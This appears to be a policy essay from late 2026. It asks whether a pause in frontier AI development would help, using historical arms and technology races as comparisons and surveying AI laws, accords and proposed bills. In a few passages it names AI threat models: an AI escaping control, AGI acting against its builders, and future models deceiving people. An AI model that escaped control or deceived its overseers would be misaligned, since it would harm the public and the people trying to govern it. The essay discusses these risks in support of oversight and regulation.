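- In the first industrial revolution, Britain gained from using machinery and iron in many trades, and not only from its celebrated cotton industry.
- In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and in much of science. The United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and standardized production.
- In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips. The United States put computers to use across its whole economy.

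Ding attributes the differences mainly to skills. A country needs a few brilliant researchers to invent a technology, but it needs many competent people to adapt it to banks, factories and hospitals. America had many ordinary engineers in the first of its two cases, and in the second its universities trained far more people in software than Japan's did.

If AI follows this pattern, a delay that let China build the best model first would matter less than US officials fear, because the American economy could still make better use of slightly worse models. China's emphasis on applying AI would also not mean it had dropped out of the competition. Halting frontier training while letting people keep using existing models would lose little of what Ding thinks matters most.

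This history offers limited comfort. Ding's theory explains economic growth over several decades, and its three cases are a small sample. It doesn't cover an AI that escapes control, or a leader that uses a few months' advantage to disable its rivals. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, since an AI that could do a skilled engineer's work could adapt itself to each new industry. That would remove the shortage of skills on which the theory relies. The theory fits AI best while AI still needs a lot of human help, which is before the stage when people worry most about who is first.

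### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Some people have already entered the AI race because they distrusted the leader. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known company trying to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

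A lawsuit later made this email public, so it is better evidence of the founders' motives than a press release. The founders soon came to distrust one another in the same way. In 2017, Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, and Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected in another email. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Musk left the board in 2018.

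OpenAI's founders were right that Google was ahead, but its lead was less secure than they feared, and OpenAI overtook it within a few years. Others then began to worry about OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Transformer reports that they were alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative to the existing leaders.

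In about eight years, the field went from one feared leader to at least four competitors. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023 to respond to OpenAI, and by 2026 the gap between the top American companies had shrunk to a couple of months.

OpenAI's founders foresaw part of the problem. The company's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Typically, this would happen when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that extremely powerful AI could be close, but they were still competing. Such a promise applies only if a company agrees that its rival is careful enough, and a company is unlikely to think that of people who left because they distrusted it.

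### Does fear of a bad leader add competitors?

Fear brought competitors into some of these races. Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat worked on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one. The British government resumed work on a bomb in 1947 because it didn't want to depend on the Americans. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. Each newcomer gave others a new reason to worry, and the Soviet Union, France and Google responded by building more or moving faster.

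But fear isn't the only reason people join a race. Stalin would surely have wanted a bomb whoever had it first. Once chatbots became profitable, investors would have funded several large AI companies even if everyone had trusted Google. So it is safer to say that distrust of the leader brought competitors in earlier and sometimes drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Drawing in such people may be important in AI, where many of the best researchers care about safety and might not have worked for a company that talked only about profit.

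A new competitor could still make the world safer if it is much more careful than the others. Suppose the existing developers have an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and a newcomer would have a 90 percent chance. If the newcomer has a 30 percent chance of being first, its entry raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 83 percent. But the tighter race makes everyone less careful, and if that lowers the chance by more than 3 percentage points, the newcomer has done more harm than good. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five at moderate enmity adds about 22 points to the chance of disaster, or about 7 per extra team. That model leaves out any good example the newcomer sets, so it probably overstates the harm. Even so, a founder would need to be very confident of being safer than the competition, and xAI's safety record suggests that good intentions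 at the start are a poor predictor of how safely a company will act later.

A leader can give others less reason to start their own programs by sharing its technology. After 1958, Britain based its nuclear weapons on American designs and bought American missiles, so it no longer needed a fully separate program. If AI development is slowed, the number of new projects will likewise depend partly on the terms offered to those who are behind. If a few companies or countries use the delay to keep their lead, others will have the same reason to start their own projects that Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, had for wanting a British bomb in 1947.

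### How much carries over to AI

| Case | Size of the lead | What people believed | What was true | Effect on safety and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb: Britain to the US, 1941–42 | About a year, in theory only | Britain could stay ahead alone | Only the US could spare the factories | Britain lost its say over the bomb's use and built its own |
| Atomic bomb: Germany, 1939–45 | None | Germany might be two years ahead | Germany had no bomb program | The US got the bomb sooner, with safety checks done in secret |
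| Atomic bomb: US monopoly, 1945–49 | 4 years | A Soviet bomb was likely in 1953 | Spies and unknown uranium deposits helped the Soviet Union | Talks on international control failed |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952–55 | 9 months to 3 years | Waiting would be dangerous | The US could probably have caught up within months | Much larger arsenals, and a British hydrogen bomb |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | The US gave up its program | Moscow thought the US was cheating | The US had stopped | A huge secret program and a deadly leak |
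| Memory chips, 1980s | Japan led for about a decade | Japan would dominate technology | Using computers mattered more than making memory | Little effect on safety |
| AI companies, from 2015 | Once perhaps years, now months | One company might control AGI | First place kept changing hands | More competitors, some of them more careful |

In every row of the table, people misjudged the size or importance of the lead. This is partly because writers remember dramatic mistakes, such as the German bomb and the missile gap, more than cases where a country judged its rival correctly and did nothing. *Are you really in a race?* collects mistaken races on purpose, but acknowledges that intelligence about rivals has sometimes been accurate, perhaps including during the battleship race of the early 1900s. So the table can't show how often people are wrong about a lead, but it does show that they can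 be wrong by years in either direction, even with spies and large budgets.

These cases also make races look safer than they were, because people can only study races that ended without a global catastrophe. Several of these cases came close to one. If the Cuban missile crisis had become a nuclear war, nobody would now be citing York's estimate of how little harm a delay would have done.

The nuclear cases apply best to questions about governments and poorly to questions about commerce. Whatever the technology, officials fear a rival's monopoly, misjudge the rival's progress, and find it hard to stop a large project. But atomic bombs had no public market, so governments could decide whether to build them. Companies would build powerful AI for profit even if no country feared another, and a government that halts it gives up medicines and economic growth as well as weapons.

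AGI also differs from the bomb because it might act against whoever builds it, whereas owners can control their bombs, apart from accidents. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, by worldspiritsockpuppet, compares AI developers to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so competition from other cities is a poor reason to pull harder. In the 1940s, the only comparable worry was that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists settled it with a calculation. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation, so the case for waiting is stronger than it was for the bomb, whoever is ahead.

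## Do laws and institutions improve if there is more time?

A delay could help governments as well as researchers. Legislators could write laws, agencies could hire and train inspectors, and governments could negotiate with one another. If that work went well, it would matter less who builds AGI first, because the same rules would apply to anyone who built it.

### What mature governance would mean

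For this purpose, governance is mature when public authorities can do four things:

- **See** what developers are doing, including with models that only their own staff use
- **Judge** how dangerous a model is without taking its developer's word for it
- **Stop** a dangerous project within days, under a law that courts will uphold
- **Restrain the leader**, even if the leader is the country's richest company or the government itself

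In the earlier example, A's unilateral delay raised B's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and that shift lowered expected value by 0.106. Suppose institutions gave both developers a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and limited B's abuse of power enough to make its world worth 0.8 instead of 0.5. The same shift would then lower expected value by only 0.036.

Institutions have this effect only on the developers they govern. An American law can make it less important whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead. But if a Chinese developer is ahead, the law doesn't help unless China adopts equally strict rules or signs an agreement.

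### Laws and agreements as of December 2026

At the start of 2023, no government required developers to report on the dangers of their most capable models. Several now do.

| Measure | Status | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes |
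| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Yes |
| White House accord | Six companies signed in September 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress | Only if Congress passes them |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments agreed to it in September 2026 | No |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for 2027 | No |

**The state laws** mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York will give them 72 hours and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the first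 state to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them or order a model off the European market. The EU has been less firm about high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Those rules were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products.

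**The White House accord** calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI.) Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

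The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is still no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promise about boards is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have a committee review compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

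**The proposals in Congress** would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced AI, and a power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one that deals directly with pacing and the only one with a Republican backer. Its sponsors describe it as a floor that states can build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

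The US–China AI safety channel came out of a summit in Washington that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The two governments also agreed to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), don't define what counts as an incident, and neither government promised to slow anything down.

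**The Manchester Compact** is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He plans to seek a deal when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the idea in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### How much has changed since 2023?

Governments have made the most progress on seeing what developers do. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and officials check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. The state laws also cover some risks from models that developers use only internally (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government's AI standards center track how far AI is automating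 AI research (Office of Rep. George Whitesides).

Officials can still miss dangerous models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless officials keep lowering it.

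Judging what the disclosures mean is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depended on methods that don't exist yet. The accord has a similar problem. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, and they write the standards themselves. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that a federal draft from June would have given the standards center $100 million a year for three years. That money could pay for a lot of testing, but Congress hasn't passed the draft.

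The American government can already stop a model in practice, as its June ban on two of Anthropic's models showed. But the ban relied on an export control law, which gives little guidance on when a model is too dangerous. Such a power is useful in an emergency and easy to abuse. The SAFE AI Act would replace it with emergency orders designed for AI. California may move first. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that the state be able to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, and his elected successor promised to start work on it in January. On 7 December, state legislators introduced a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a much milder bill.

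There has been very little progress on restraining whoever leads. Even the EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses. Large fines may not worry a leading company much. The July version of FRONTIER allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). One violation lasting a year would cost a company at most $365 million, or about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation when it went public in November.

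### How long rules took in the past

| Technology | Starting point | Rules | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First test, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 years |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Scientists' warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Gene splicing | Asilomar meeting, 1975 | US guidelines, 1976 | 16 months |

Gene splicing is the most encouraging precedent for a delay. In 1974 leading American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. The biologists knew what they wanted to do with the time, and few laboratories could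 do the experiments. Many of these depended on government grants, so the NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money, and hardly anyone was making a profit yet. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they don't need grants and have a great deal to lose from a delay.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took much longer and restrained the leaders least. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, while every other country that signed gave up the right to build any. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but it is a poor precedent for hoping that more time will produce rules that bind the leading country.

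The Montreal Protocol did bind the leaders. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years. Around 1980, when new rules looked less likely, it cut back its research on substitutes. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

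DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides. Rules that applied only in America would have helped its foreign competitors. It was also well placed to sell substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted the cheaper product. The leading AI companies are in a similar position when they ask for a slowdown that binds their rivals too. Their self-interest doesn't make such a rule bad, since the Montreal Protocol worked very well. But an AI company that has to hold back its best model may not have a substitute to sell, as DuPont did.

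The CFC ban was also easier to enforce than limits on AI training would be, because CFCs can be detected in the atmosphere and secret AI training can't be detected this way. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was breaking the ban, and they later traced much of the gas to eastern China.

The intervals in the table depend on when you start counting. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning but only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Governments can move quickly once they are frightened, especially if experts have already worked out what to do. The American–Chinese channel fits this pattern, since it came at most a few months after the summer's AI incidents.

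### Could anyone have used the time in 2023?

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models.

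He makes a similar argument about laws in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but not exactly how, or how to test for the danger. Laws written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

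He is probably right about much of the alignment research, but his argument is weaker for institutions. The 2023 letter asked developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside auditors, and asked governments to use it to create regulators, track large stocks of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. None of this work has to wait for an AI that can deceive people. A government can learn where the chips are, hire technical staff and protect whistleblowers without knowing which danger will come first.

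Amodei's account supports this reply. He writes that Anthropic decided in those years that transparency was the right policy because it would help people see the risks as they emerged. Yet California's transparency law did not take effect until January 2026. By June, he worried that even the policies then gaining support were at least a year behind the technology. Six more months would have made up half of that year if governments had used them.

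Slowing AI down might not help rules arrive in time. Suppose governments start writing rules only after the first alarming incidents, the rules take 18 months, and critical capabilities arrive 12 months after the incidents. The rules then come six months too late. A six-month pause in AI development after the incidents would let the rules arrive on time. The same pause before the incidents would delay the incidents too, so the rules would still be six months late. An early pause helps only if people use it to prepare. If they could do six months of the work in advance, the rules would be ready just in time.

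Governments are now alarmed and have draft laws, and researchers have models worth studying, which is good reason to expect more from a delay now than in 2023. But the delay has to be long enough for laws to take effect and for governments to build the institutions to enforce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, while Hashim and colleagues report that AI able to train its own more powerful successor could, by some accounts, arrive as soon as next summer. Lifland estimates that the waiting period Amodei wants in law would add only about two months. A government could hire an inspector in that time, but it could not set up an inspection agency.

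### Why more time might not help

**Lobbying** can grow with the industry. The political group Leading the Future started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A year later it was struggling and reported no new donations in its latest quarter, while groups that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. So political spending doesn't always succeed, and it doesn't all come from opponents of regulation. But most kinds of delay let companies keep selling their existing models, and some of those profits will go into politics.

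Companies that ask for rules may want weak ones. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. If that is right, a careful leader's influence in Washington is less valuable than its supporters hope.

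Attention fades after an incident. In mid-September, after the summer's attacks and Amodei's first essay, two senators from opposite parties pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then, eleven AI bills had passed committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, none of the three main proposals for frontier AI was law. The forecaster Nate Silver guessed in November that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would change the politics very quickly. If he is right, a delay that prevents such a disruption could also remove the pressure for a law.

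Still, the proposals became tougher that autumn, when fading attention should have made them weaker. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the leading House draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws.

Laws can also be weakened after they pass. The EU's proposed postponement shows how easily a deadline can slip once industry complains about the cost. Loosening rules is sometimes sensible. American officials relaxed the gene-splicing guidelines from the late 1970s onward, when the work turned out to be safer than people had feared. More time lets a regulator correct rules that are too strict or too lax, but improvement depends on whether it responds to evidence or to pressure from the companies it regulates.

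**A leading government** may write rules for everyone except itself. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The director of national intelligence runs the accord's oversight task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Intelligence officials are well placed to learn what companies are doing, but they also have obvious uses for the strongest models and a habit of secrecy.

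Amodei wants any power to block AI models to include safeguards against political favoritism, and he wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation. These rules protect people only while courts and legislatures are willing to enforce them against a president.

An international body could in principle restrain whoever leads in AI. The Toda Peace Institute proposes a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. It would represent more than one coalition and work alongside the United Nations. The institute also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards, which would answer the complaint that Americans are writing rules for American benefit. But the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the body could restrain them only if both had already agreed to it.

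### What could be ready in one, three and ten years?

These forecasts assume that governments stay about as worried as they were in December 2026, and that AI progress is slow enough for the institutions to still matter once they are set up.

| Time from now | Could plausibly be ready | Probably not ready |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Incident reporting in several states, outside auditors at the main American companies, an emergency power to halt a model, a working line to Beijing | Regulators that can test frontier models well themselves |
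| Three years | A US regulator with its own evaluators inside companies, two rounds of audits in Illinois, a narrow US–China deal on a few dangers | Inspections strong enough to enforce a long worldwide slowdown |
| Ten years | A treaty with inspections, and an international body to run them | Reliable limits on what the leading governments do with their own AI |

Most of the one-year list depends on laws and promises that already exist, but the emergency power would need a new law. California could pass one early in 2027, though companies would probably challenge it in court. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

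The three-year list requires Congress to act soon. If the SAFE AI Act became law in the middle of 2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028, leaving the regulator about a year to gain experience. Hiring may be the hardest part, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more. Three years should also be enough to build the equipment for monitoring a limited deal with China, but negotiating the deal could easily take longer.

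A treaty within ten years would be faster than the ones on nuclear weapons and ozone, but it is plausible because AI already frightens officials in both countries and few companies make the necessary chips. Ten years is also long enough for companies to capture a regulator, or for a government to dismantle it.

American institutions could make it matter much less within three years which American company leads. Doing the same for countries would probably take closer to ten years, and even then the two strongest governments might accept limits on everyone's AI except their own.
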